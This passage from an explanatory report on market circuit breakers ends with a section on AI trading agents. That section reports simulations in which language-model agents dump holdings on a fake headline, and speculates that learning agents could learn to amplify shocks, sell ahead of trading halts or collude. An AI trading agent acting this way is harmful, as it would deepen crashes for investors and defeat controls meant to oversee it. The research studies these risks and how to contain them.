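In September 2010 the SEC also approved clearer rules on cancelling trades. When a disruption affects more than 20 stocks, exchanges cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price, usually the last price before the disruption. On 6 May 2010 exchanges had chosen a 60% threshold, and only after the market closed. Under the 30% threshold, the investor who sold Procter & Gamble shares 36% below their earlier price would have got them back. More importantly for the feedback loop, a firm that knows in advance which trades will stand has less reason to stop buying when prices fall.

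The SEC's Market Access Rule, also adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach a stock exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, repeat an earlier order by mistake, or have an implausible price or size. Brokers can no longer let customers bypass these checks.

The checks can stop a faulty program from starting a crash, but they are poorly suited to stopping a feedback loop between programs that are working as intended. A broker sees its own customers' orders and cannot tell how other firms' programs will respond. The Sell Algorithm placed orders that its owner intended and could afford. It also traded futures, which the SEC's rule does not cover.

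### Stop Logic and the futures market

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic, which paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds in 2010, acts before a chain of stop-loss orders has moved the price. Traders can still enter and cancel orders while matching is stopped, so the pause can change the price at which the stop-loss orders execute.

In the earlier example, a trade at 1,060 triggered stop-loss orders to sell 800 contracts. Suppose buyers want 200 contracts at 1,058, 400 at 1,054 and 300 at 1,050, so filling all the sell orders at once would take the price down to 1,050. During the pause, new buyers offer to take 700 contracts at 1,057. Buyers now want 900 contracts at 1,057 or higher, so the reopening auction can fill all the stop-loss orders at 1,057. The price has fallen three points instead of ten, and stop-loss orders set between 1,057 and 1,050 are not triggered.

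But traders can use the same five seconds to withdraw. If the buyers at 1,058 and 1,054 cancel and nobody replaces them, the price will have to fall further than it would have without the pause. Stop Logic also responds only to stop-loss orders, so a fall caused by ordinary market orders would not activate it.

Futures trading also stops during a market-wide halt in shares. Under a rule in place since October 2020, the E-mini reopens five minutes before the halt ends, so that share investors can see a current futures price before their market reopens. That month the exchange also widened the overnight price limit on S&P 500 futures from 5% to 7%, to match the first threshold for a market-wide halt.

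### Overnight trading in 2026

Exchanges including Nasdaq and NYSE Arca planned to start trading shares overnight at 9:00 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026. With so few orders waiting, even a modest sale can move the price a lot.

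Limit up-limit down applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. In August 2026, the SEC approved separate price bands for trading between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m. (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). These bands stay fixed all night. The lower limit is 20% below the official closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. Leveraged funds and very low-priced shares have wider bands.

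Suppose a share closes at $40 and drops to $36 by 7:45 p.m. after a poor earnings report. Its overnight band runs from $28.80 to $48, so it can trade as much as 28% below its closing price.

Overnight bands limit how far trades can move a share's price, but reaching the edge of a band does not trigger the short pause and auction that give buyers time to arrive during the day. The share's main exchange can halt trading if the band keeps buyers and sellers from finding a price, but the share then stays closed for the rest of the night. The SEC reasoned that it would be better to reopen when more traders are present.

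The overnight limits also differ between linked markets. S&P 500 futures cannot fall more than 7%, while a fund that tracks the same index can fall 20%. If futures reached their limit, investors who still wanted to sell could sell shares of the fund or of individual companies instead. The Task Force wanted coordinated halts to prevent this shift. The exchanges consider the overnight bands a first phase and plan to propose revised ones after studying how trading develops.

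## Have circuit breakers worked?

US market-wide circuit breakers have stopped trading on only five days since the exchanges adopted them in October 1988: 27 October 1997 and four days in March 2020. Pauses in single shares are far more common. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them within a week.

### What would count as success

A successful halt would make the total fall smaller, bring buyers back before trading resumes, or reduce overshooting, the part of a fall that soon reverses. Overshooting is the easiest of these to measure:

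recovery ratio = (later price − lowest price) / (starting price − lowest price)

On 6 May 2010, the E-mini recovered nearly all of its steep fall within half an hour of its low. In 1987, the Dow recovered only about 30% of its fall since 13 October in the days after the crash. An ideal circuit breaker could therefore have prevented nearly all of the steep fall in 2010. In 1987, it might have prevented only the part that was recovered, if the rest reflected a lasting change in what investors thought shares were worth.

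The effect of a trading halt is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same day without it. Comparing the minutes before and after a halt is misleading, because halts begin during extreme selling, which usually eases on its own. A market that has lost 7% in five minutes will probably fall more slowly over the next fifteen whether or not trading stops.

Days when the market fell almost far enough for a halt are not a clean comparison either, because traders on those days also knew that a halt was close and may have changed their behaviour. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found the evidence still inconclusive, partly because there was so little data.

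### The magnet effect in theory

The main theoretical objection to circuit breakers is the magnet effect, in which traders sell sooner because a halt is near and so bring the halt closer. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed how this could happen. A trader with a large holding to sell normally spreads the sale over time so that new buyers can arrive between orders. When a halt is close, a trader who waits may be unable to sell at all, so the trader sells early at a worse price. This moves the market closer to the threshold and gives other traders a reason to do the same.

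Fear of a trading halt can cause one, even if it changes traders' behaviour only slightly. Suppose the market is down 4%, a halt begins at 7%, and news arrives that would lower prices by another 1% on its own. With a feedback gain of 0.6, the further fall is 1%/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5%, so the market ends up down about 6.5% and trading continues. If fear of the halt makes traders sell slightly more after each fall, raising the gain to 0.7, the further fall is about 3.3%. The market is then down about 7.3%, which triggers the halt.

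Subrahmanyam also considered two linked markets that halt together, one more liquid than the other. Traders who fear a halt move some of their trading to the less liquid market, where prices become more volatile. A rule that makes the main market look calmer may therefore have moved the volatility elsewhere.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar result by a different route. Some investors in their model are more optimistic than others and borrow to buy extra shares. Borrowing is tolerable while they can sell quickly if prices fall, but a halt would leave them stuck with both the shares and the debt. The effect builds up in steps:

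1. Bad news moves the price towards the threshold.
2. Optimistic investors reduce their borrowing before trading stops, so they sell.
3. The buyers are more pessimistic investors, who will pay only a lower price.
4. The price falls further than the news alone would justify, which makes a halt more likely.

In the model of Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), a circuit breaker lowers prices and raises volatility even on days when it never halts trading, because investors anticipate a possible halt. Trading also surges near the threshold, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. A halt does damage when investors trade mainly to share risk, but it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

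A review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reports that in most other models, too, any trading halt is harmful compared with free trading, because prices cannot reflect new information while the market is closed. But the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms expected halts to help mainly by giving buyers time to arrive, and a model in which buyers are always present cannot show that benefit.

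The opposite reaction is also plausible. A seller who thinks prices are temporarily too low and that the halt will attract buyers has a reason to wait for it. Theory alone cannot show which reaction is stronger.

### 27 October 1997

The first market-wide halt gave researchers two thresholds to compare: the 350-point fall that stopped trading for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m., and the 550-point fall that closed the market at 3:30. SEC staff interviewed the most active firms and measured trading in S&P 500 shares during each part of the day:

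| Period | Average fall per minute | Average cost of trading, per share |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01% | 10.6 cents |
| 1:03 to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03% | 12.9 cents |
| 3:06 to 3:30 p.m. | 0.10% | 18.1 cents |

The cost of trading here is the effective spread on the shares that traded on the New York exchange. The effective spread is twice the gap between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices.

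Evidence of a magnet effect before the first halt is weak. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the threshold, then rose about 70 points. Trading volume did not jump just before the halt, as it should have if investors were hurrying to sell. A few firms said that institutions had sold somewhat faster, and several said that customers who had been buying earlier pulled back.

The second threshold, at 550 points, looks different. Prices fell more than three times as fast after the market reopened, and nearly all the firms told SEC staff that this threshold had a strong magnet effect. Some selling appears to have moved to index futures, which traders could sell faster in the limited time left. But prices fell fastest at about 3:12 and again at about 3:24, and the fall slowed just before the threshold. SEC staff thought a magnet effect was possible but that a single event could not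 prove it.

The difference between the two thresholds makes sense if traders care about how long they might be unable to trade. They would have to wait half an hour after the market reached the first threshold, but after the second they would be stuck with unwanted shares overnight. One firm lost more than $1 million because the market closed early, before it could exit an option position.

Not everyone reacted to the thresholds. Firms that traded baskets of shares with quantitative models said they had not built halts into those models and could not add them in an afternoon. A program that responds only to prices cannot rush to sell ahead of a halt, so the magnet effect depends on people or on programs designed with the rule in mind.

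The halt had little effect. Most firms waited, and few stocks had order imbalances large enough for the exchange to publish. The next morning the Dow lost another 2.6% before rising sharply, and it closed up 4.7%. Its recovery ratio, measured from the close before the crash to the end of that second day, was about 0.7, so neither the halt nor the early close prevented a large overshoot.

### 24 August 2015

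The rules for individual shares introduced after the 2010 crash faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about the Chinese economy led to heavy selling around the world. Limit up-limit down paused trading 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that consists mostly of ETFs. These products averaged more than three pauses each, although 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

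The trouble began when trading opened in New York. By 9:35 a.m. the New York exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to an SEC research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. As in May 2010, market makers could not reliably value or hedge ETFs when so many share prices were missing or doubtful, so they offered to trade far less. In the opening minutes, which are always the thinnest of the day, market depth in exchange-traded products was more than 90% below its usual level for that time.

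Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared the funds that paused with those that did not. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds that lost the most depth were five times as likely as those that lost the least. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund usually followed the S&P 500. Funds that followed it closely were up to 21 times as likely to pause, and investors who want to sell the whole market quickly tend to sell such funds. A fund's size and normal depth did not predict a pause.

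These results explain why prices moved far enough to trigger trading pauses, but the pauses added to the problem. Pauses in the stocks a fund held made the fund harder to value, and traders could not use the fund to hedge while it was paused itself. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that limits on reopening prices also slowed the funds' recovery.

Suppose a fund's price has fallen to $30, though the stocks it owns are worth $40 per fund share, and the exchange allows it to reopen no more than 5% away from its last price. Even if buyers are willing to pay $39, it reopens at $31.50. The new price band reaches only 10% higher, to $34.65. The rising price soon hits that limit and trading pauses again, so a rule meant to give buyers time keeps them from paying a reasonable price.

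The price bands also failed to pause trading during some large falls. Six of the 41 largest companies traded more than 20% below their previous close soon after opening, but trading paused in only one of them. The band started from each share's opening price, and during the first 15 minutes it was twice its normal width. A large company's share that opened 12% lower could fall another 10%, to about 21% below the previous close, before reaching the band's lower limit. The exchanges removed the wider opening bands for some securities in February 2020.

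A market-wide halt did not occur because the official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2%, less than the 7% threshold. The index still included Friday's closing prices for New York shares that had not opened, the same distortion that misled index arbitrageurs on 19 October 1987. The largest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, and its holdings fell 8% when valued at current prices, so an index based on current prices would probably have passed the threshold. It is unknown whether a halt would have helped, but shares could have reopened together instead of a few at a time.

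### China, January 2016

China's circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds that day, and again on 7 January within half an hour of the opening. On both days, trading lasted only a few minutes after the first halt before the market closed. The regulator suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January.

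The design made a magnet effect likely because, after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. Under the US rule, only a 20% fall closes the market early.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examines both days and concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility. Individual investors do most of the trading in China, so the results may not apply to markets where institutions dominate.

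*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found signs that some traders hurried to buy, not sell, before a market-wide halt. It looked at a small group of shares that rose to their daily price ceilings while the market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a halt. That fits Subrahmanyam's argument that a halt makes people bring forward whatever trades they had planned.

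Shares might have fallen without the circuit breaker, because the Chinese currency was weakening and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices also continued to fall after the regulator suspended the circuit breaker. But the index closed down only about 5% on 11 January and about 6% on 26 January, whereas under the suspended rule a 5% fall had twice become a 7% fall within minutes. Two days with the rule and two without it are a very small sample, but the comparison supports the view that the second threshold, at 7%, attracted selling.

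### March 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic was the first test of the thresholds that the SEC approved in 2012. Each trading halt followed a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the time of each halt.

| Date | Start of the halt | S&P 500 change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
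| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. The halts did not end those declines, although the declines might have been larger without them. The market did not fall as far as the 13% threshold on any of the four days.

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members represented the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, and it had advisers from large trading firms and investment managers, so it was partly judging its members' own rules. But it had detailed records, and academic studies give some support to its conclusion.

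*Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the World Federation of Exchanges, used trades and quotes from the four days. It reports that after trading resumed, returns became steadier, trading costs fell and selling pressure eased. Traders also tended to hold back from aggressive orders just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports results that seem less favourable at first. It used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in trading around the halts with changes in a comparison group. Volatility and spreads were higher immediately after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, which is what a halt is supposed to achieve. The two studies are compatible if trading was expensive just after the reopening and became cheaper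 later.

A market-wide halt stops trading in every US share at once, so no group of US shares keeps trading to show what would have happened without the halt. Researchers have to rely on comparisons with other days or other markets, and few days resembled those of March 2020.

Chen and his co-authors found evidence against circuit breakers. According to MIT Sloan, E-mini data from 2013 to 2020 matched their model's predictions, including higher volatility close to the threshold for a halt. However, volatility also tends to rise whenever prices fall sharply, and the market came near a 7% fall on only a handful of days in that period.

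The timing of the halts makes the disagreement hard to resolve. Three began within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier share trading to examine for signs of panic or restraint. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. Only the 18 March halt followed a gradual decline, which lasted about two hours.

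Before each of the three early halts, the E-mini had fallen to its overnight limit of 5%. Traders who thought it was worth 8% less could not sell it at that price until the morning. Some of the fall in the first few minutes was therefore a delayed adjustment to overnight news. A feedback loop may have added to the fall, but the timing alone is poor evidence for one.

### No market-wide halt since

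No US market-wide halt appears to have occurred between 18 March 2020 and early December 2026. The S&P 500's largest closing fall in that period was about 6%, on 4 April 2025. The index fell 4.4% on 5 November 2026 amid concern about data-center policy and the value of AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% that day, but only a fall in the S&P 500 can trigger a market-wide halt.

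The 1997 rule would have stopped trading on both days. A fall of 350 points is now less than 1% of the Dow, which lost more than 1,800 points on 5 November. In 1997, 350 points was 4.54% of the Dow, and a fall of that percentage would still have been enough for a halt in April 2025. The higher thresholds have thus prevented some halts, and on both days the market stopped falling before it reached 7% without one.

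### Price jumps that last a second

Some price moves are too small and too fast for any of these rules. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied moves of more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades, in less than 1.5 seconds. They examined 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 shares in both groups.

They found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A little over half were falls. The increase is less dramatic than it looks, because 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on one day, 28 January. This happened during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on falling prices had to buy shares to limit their losses.

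Unusually large orders do not seem to explain most of these jumps. The largest changes in the best buying or selling price tended to follow small amounts of trading, and spreads had usually begun to widen before the jump started. Henrichs and his co-authors think traders cancel waiting orders, which leaves a gap in the order book, and an ordinary market order then moves the price across it.

By this account, most of the jumps are short, isolated events rather than feedback loops. They cluster just after the market opens and just after it closes, when order books are thin. However, the data contained only the best buying and selling prices, so they did not show gaps deeper in the order book or who cancelled orders.

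Limit up-limit down does not respond to such events, which are usually too small to reach the edge of the price band and too short to trigger a pause. A narrower band would not necessarily be better. Henrichs and colleagues used the recovery ratio to follow prices after each jump and found that most at first stayed near their new level. Within 50 to 100 trades, it was usually clear whether a share would recover almost fully or only in part. In a busy share, that many trades can take less than a minute, so a five-minute pause could delay a recovery already under way.

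An investor whose order executes during the jump typically loses only 0.8% or a little more. A greater danger is that the jump triggers stop-loss orders or other programs that react to the price. The study found few cases in which the price kept moving in the same direction afterwards, which suggests that jumps seldom triggered such reactions in its two years of data.

### Which designs have support

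The strongest case is for price bands, because they prevent sales at absurd prices even if buyers do not return. The events of August 2015 are a reason to improve opening and reopening procedures, not to allow trades at any price.

Short pauses also seem less likely than long ones to cause a rush to sell. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 brief interruptions on two large European markets and found no magnet effect. Instead, trading slowed as prices neared the trigger. The sample is far larger than is possible in any study of market-wide halts, but a brief pause in one share threatens a seller much less than the closure of a whole market. The clearest signs of a magnet effect, in New York in 1997 and in China in 2016, came before halts that closed the market for the day.

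That pattern favours the current US thresholds, which put the full closure far below the first pause, over both of those earlier designs. The MWCB Working Group considered lowering the first threshold to 5% but decided against it, citing experience with thresholds that were too low. No one yet knows how traders would behave if the market fell 17% or 18% and was close to the 20% threshold for an early close.

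A more radical proposal is to halt trading when volatility, not the price, reaches a set level. In the model described in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, this weakens the magnet effect because traders have no fixed price to race towards. No evidence from an exchange is available to confirm this for a whole market, and traders might learn to anticipate a volatility threshold too.

No circuit breaker design can reverse a real change in value. If a pandemic makes companies worth 20% less, a halt can only postpone the fall in their share prices. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero on Sunday 15 March 2020, and the market still fell 7% in the first second of trading the next morning. Holding prices up in such conditions benefits people who have not yet sold at the expense of those who buy from them.

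A pause is also a poor remedy for fear that a large firm cannot pay its debts. It gives banks and clearinghouses time to check, which may be enough if the fear is unfounded. But a firm that needs cash for a margin call cannot raise it by selling shares while the market is closed, so a long halt could make the shortage worse. In October 1987 the Federal Reserve addressed this fear directly by supporting lending. The 1997 halt did not test how well a pause works in this situation, because none of the firms SEC staff interviewed had run short of capital or cash.

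## Do AI trading agents create the same feedback loops?

In simulations, trading agents built on AI models can sell together as automated strategies did in 1987, and agents that learn from experience can start following trends without being programmed to. Nobody appears to have traced an actual crash to such agents.

The research covers two kinds of agent. One uses a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, to interpret news and prices and decide what to trade. The other learns a strategy by trial and error, adjusting its trades to increase a reward, usually profit. Anyone who knew a portfolio insurer's formula could calculate its next sale, but the owner of an AI agent may not know how it will respond to a falling market until prices fall.

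### How much trading AI agents do

Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly, according to *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents, but that figure covers every kind of task, not just trading.

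Some private investors already let agents trade for them. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Assuming each held $10,000, the total would be $1.5 billion. Portfolio insurance covered at least 40 times as much in 1987, when the stock market was far smaller.

Many more people ask AI for advice. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, of whom 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. Most of these users may still place their own orders. Nobody knows precisely how much money AI agents control, so Kohli assumes values from 1% to 15% of the market.

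Price data from one heavily automated market show no sign of a loop. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, reports a test on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. It uses the variance ratio:

variance ratio = variance of two-hour returns / (2 × variance of one-hour returns)

The ratio is above 1 if price moves tend to continue and below 1 if they tend to reverse. It was between 1.010 and 1.017, statistically indistinguishable from 1. An hourly test would miss a loop that lasts a few minutes, like the one in 2010, and the data do not show which traders were AI agents.

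### One false headline

Wang and Saxena tested how three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, managed a single shareholding. All three sold the whole holding after one fake headline. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

The researchers then fed these decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and the orders arrived at almost the same time. The agents were responding to the headline and would have sold even if the price had not moved, so the crash did not need a feedback loop.

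A second experiment did involve a loop. It started with a simulated crash about as deep as that of May 2010, in which the price fell 9.2%. Adding 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened it to 17.3%. Taking 9.2% as the initial shock in the formula s/(1 − g) gives a feedback gain of

g = 1 − 9.2/17.3 ≈ 0.47

The simulated gain is close to the gain of about 0.5 that Kyle and Obizhaeva's proportional formula implies for portfolio insurance in 1987. But the similarity means little, because the simulated gain depends on how many agents the researchers added. In a real market, it would depend on how much the agents have to sell compared with the depth of the order book, and the sales of 400 agents could be large or negligible relative to that depth.

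The limit up-limit down rule did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. But on a real exchange, the rule's price bands block extreme trades even without a pause, so the number of pauses does not show how far prices could fall under the full rule.

Two controls prevented both the headline crash and the deeper fall, and they worked across 15 variations of the simulation. One was a switch that froze an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to respond. The other was a loss limit that ordinary code enforced, so the model could not override it.

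Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic papers and found that none described a way to stop trading without consulting the model. Seven of the papers came with code, and none of that code enforced a position limit or stop-loss outside the model. However, none of it could place orders either, so it had little need for a loss limit. A company or broker that turned one of these prototypes into a product might add its own controls.

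A freeze is also safest when the agents are sellers, as they were in this simulation. If AI agents supplied many of a market's buy orders, freezing them all at once would remove those orders. Trading firms' separate safety checks had that effect in many individual shares on 6 May 2010.

### Shared models or shared rules

AI agents could sell at the same time because they share a language model, because they receive the same false information, or because the software that manages their risk follows the same rules. Kohli built a simulation to separate these causes.

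Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Share returns come from real US data for 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades then move prices by an amount that grows with the square root of their size. The simulation uses random numbers for the views instead of running actual language models, and adjusts them to match estimates of how often such models agree with one another.

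Two automatic rules can make the agents sell:

- Half the agents have a volatility target. If the target is 10% and measured volatility rises to 20%, the agent halves its holding of shares.
- Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the holding once the client has lost more than 15% from the portfolio's peak.

Both resemble portfolio insurance.

Kohli first calculated how many independent investors the agents' views amount to:

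N = 1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. The share of the rest that is common to all language models is ρ, set at 0.48. H is the sum of the model providers' squared market shares. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. This gives N = 2.0, so the views of millions of clients vary about as much as those of two independent investors. Splitting the market among very many providers would raise N only to 3.5, because the models would still have much in common.

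Such uniform views did not cause crashes in the simulation. Agents that agree mostly move money from some shares to others, which affects the prices of individual shares much more than the index. When agents held strong views and controlled 5% of the market, their trades lowered the index by 2.05% in a bad week (one that only 1% of five-day periods exceed) if their views were independent, and by 1.44% if they all used one provider. Part of this result depends on the square-root form of price impact. When impact was proportional to the amount sold, Kohli found no clear effect of concentration in either direction.

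Concentration did matter when false information reached only one provider. The table shows the largest fall in the index that a false, pessimistic signal lasting five days caused:

| Agents that received the false signal | Share of all agents | Largest fall in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Users of every provider | 100% | 1.22% |
| Users of the largest chatbot provider | 80% | 1.05% |
| Users of the largest provider to businesses | 40% | 0.67% |
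| Users of one of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |

Using many providers limits the damage if one fails or is hacked, but it offers almost no protection against a false report that all the models treat as true.

The automatic rules and the speed of trading explained most of the joint selling. Kohli compared the AI agents with an older kind of automated adviser that trades on the same views but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, with reviews spread over the month. In a bad week, the AI agents' trades lowered the index 1.5 to 1.9 times as far as the older advisers' trades did. The comparison is imprecise. With 5% of the market under AI agents, the estimated ratio was 1.82 plus or minus 0.79, so the true difference could be small.

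Joint selling of this kind need not involve a strong feedback loop. Kohli tested a warning index based on the size of the agents' daily trading, market volatility and price impact. It explained 56% of the variation in later joint selling across simulated markets not used to fit it, whether or not it included the estimated feedback gain. Even in a harsher version, in which every agent had automatic selling rules and price impact was proportional to sales, the estimated gain reached only 0.06. These estimates are averages over calm and stressed days, so the gain in a crash could be higher. But they suggest that the agents sold together mainly because they had all measured the same rise in volatility, and much less because one round of selling set off another.

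### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also added the agents to real price records from seven periods of market stress. With 10% of the market, they deepened the fall of early 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, from 39.7% to about 48%, and the 1998 fall by 2.5 points. In 2008, the market's low point was 1.5 points higher with the agents, because they sold early in the decline and started buying again before it ended.

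Fast crashes are therefore the main danger in this model. In a slow decline, agents that react to volatility have time to sell and return to the market. But the 2020 prices already reflected sales by real funds with similar rules, so the additional fall would be smaller if AI agents replaced those funds instead of joining them. The simulation also moves in steps of one day, so it cannot reproduce a crash that lasts half an hour.

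The remedies that worked in the simulation changed the automatic rules. Giving agents different volatility and loss thresholds, spreading their trades over several days and limiting their combined trading reduced the fall in a bad week by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. A package of rule changes cut the additional fall in 2020 from 8.6 points to 2.5. Spreading clients among more model providers had almost no effect, and adding random variation to the agents' views made joint selling worse.

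### Learning to follow a trend

Kohli's agents never change their rules. Aldridge studies agents that can learn, in a mathematical model of a cryptocurrency market where a formula sets the price.

The formula sets prices in an automated market maker, a pool of two assets that anyone can trade with, by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, the price is $1 per token. A buyer who adds $10 brings the dollars to $1,010, so the pool must end up with 990.1 tokens, and the price rises to $1.02. Adding 1% to the pool's dollars therefore raises the price by about 2%. The formula has no way to stop trading, an option that market makers had in 1987 and 2010.

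Some traders in the model are herd-followers, who buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Profit-seeking agents can join them, trade against them or stay out. An agent that joins the trend closes its position in the next period and earns on average

profit = λhq − κ

λ is price impact, h is the amount the herd-followers trade, q is the probability that the next price move has the same direction as the last, and κ is the fee for opening and closing a position. When more agents join the trend, q rises, so joining becomes more profitable for everyone else.

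The table uses Aldridge's example, with λ = 1, h = 0.3 and κ = 0.2. The last column shows how many periods in a row the price falls, on average, once it starts falling.

| Profit-seeking agents that join the trend | q | Profit per unit traded | Average length of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | −0.015 | 2.6 periods |
| Half | 0.70 | 0.011 | 3.4 periods |
| All | 0.72 | 0.016 | 3.6 periods |

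In this example, following the trend loses money if fewer than about 21% of agents do it and makes money if more do. Aldridge simulated learning agents from two starting points. When 15% of them followed the trend at the start, the proportion fell to 0.9%. When 40% did, it rose to 98%. The agents had the same goal and learned in the same way in both cases, so testing a single agent would not have shown which outcome to expect.

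Trading against the herd is never profitable in this model, because nothing ties the price to an outside value. In real markets, a buyer of a company's shares can wait for its earnings to justify a higher price, and an arbitrageur can compare the price of a future with the prices of the underlying shares. Aldridge's result is therefore most relevant to assets whose value is hard to judge, or to periods too short for value investors to act. It does not show that AI agents in the stock market will all become trend followers.

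Measuring volatility would not reveal such a change. Aldridge proves that a market in which traders follow the last move can have the same volatility, trading volume and frequency of large losses as one in which they trade against it. In one example, falls last 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. A regulator would have to look at the order of price moves instead, for example with the variance ratio. In Kohli's simulation, too, giving AI agents 15% of the market made bad weeks worse but raised annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%.

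### When market makers leave and return

Aldridge then adds competing market makers, who earn a spread for taking the other side of the herd's trades. In the example, the market makers shorten falls from 2.6 periods to 2.0 if no profit-seeking agents join the trend. When several of them absorb the herd's selling, prices are less likely to keep falling, so they all lose less on what they buy. But when some leave, the rest face longer falls and have more reason to leave too.

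As a result, market makers disappear suddenly. In the example, they all stay until the amount of trend-following money passes 0.51, and then they all leave. They return only once it falls below 0.21, because between 0.21 and 0.51 a market maker who came back alone would lose money.

The sudden collapse resembles May 2010, but the slow recovery does not, since most prices that day recovered within half an hour. One possible reason is that traders in 2010 could compare prices with those of half an hour earlier, a reference point that the model does not include.

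In Aldridge's analysis, paying market makers more works better than charging all traders a higher fee. The fee can drive out trend followers, but it never makes trading against the herd profitable for those who remain. Paying market makers to supply liquidity keeps them in the market under a wider range of conditions and lets them return sooner after a collapse.

### Planning around other traders

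A learning agent could learn that its own sales prompt others to sell, and trade on that. Aldridge cites a 1990 model by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues in which rational speculators amplify the trades of investors who buy after rises and sell after falls. The speculators trade early because they correctly expect others to follow, so the amplification doesn't require a faulty trading rule.

The profit comes from trend followers' selling. Suppose a program borrows one unit of an asset and sells it, which lowers the price from 100 to 99, so the program receives 99.50 on average. If nobody reacts, buying the unit back raises the price to 100 and costs 99.50 on average, so the program makes no profit. But if trend followers respond to the fall by selling, and the price drops to 98.40, buying the unit back raises the price to 99.40 and costs 98.90 on average. The program makes 0.60, the amount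 by which the trend followers lowered the price.

The institutions that sold ahead of portfolio insurers in October 1987 had to work out what the insurers planned to do. A learning agent needs only enough experience of falling prices to learn that selling early is profitable, and its owner might not know it has learned this.

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the possibility that AI trading agents could create the same feedback loops. Reuters (2024) quotes him as saying that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock." He also mentioned research suggesting that such agents might collude.

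Agents that plan ahead would make some of the proposed remedies less reliable. Kohli's simulated agents cause less damage when they spread their sales over several days, but no other trader in the simulation exploits the delay. In a real market, a learning agent could detect the first day's sales and sell ahead of the rest. Circuit breakers could also become less reliable because, unlike the quantitative models of 1997, an agent trained on data that included trading halts might learn to sell before one.

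### Could better models steady prices?

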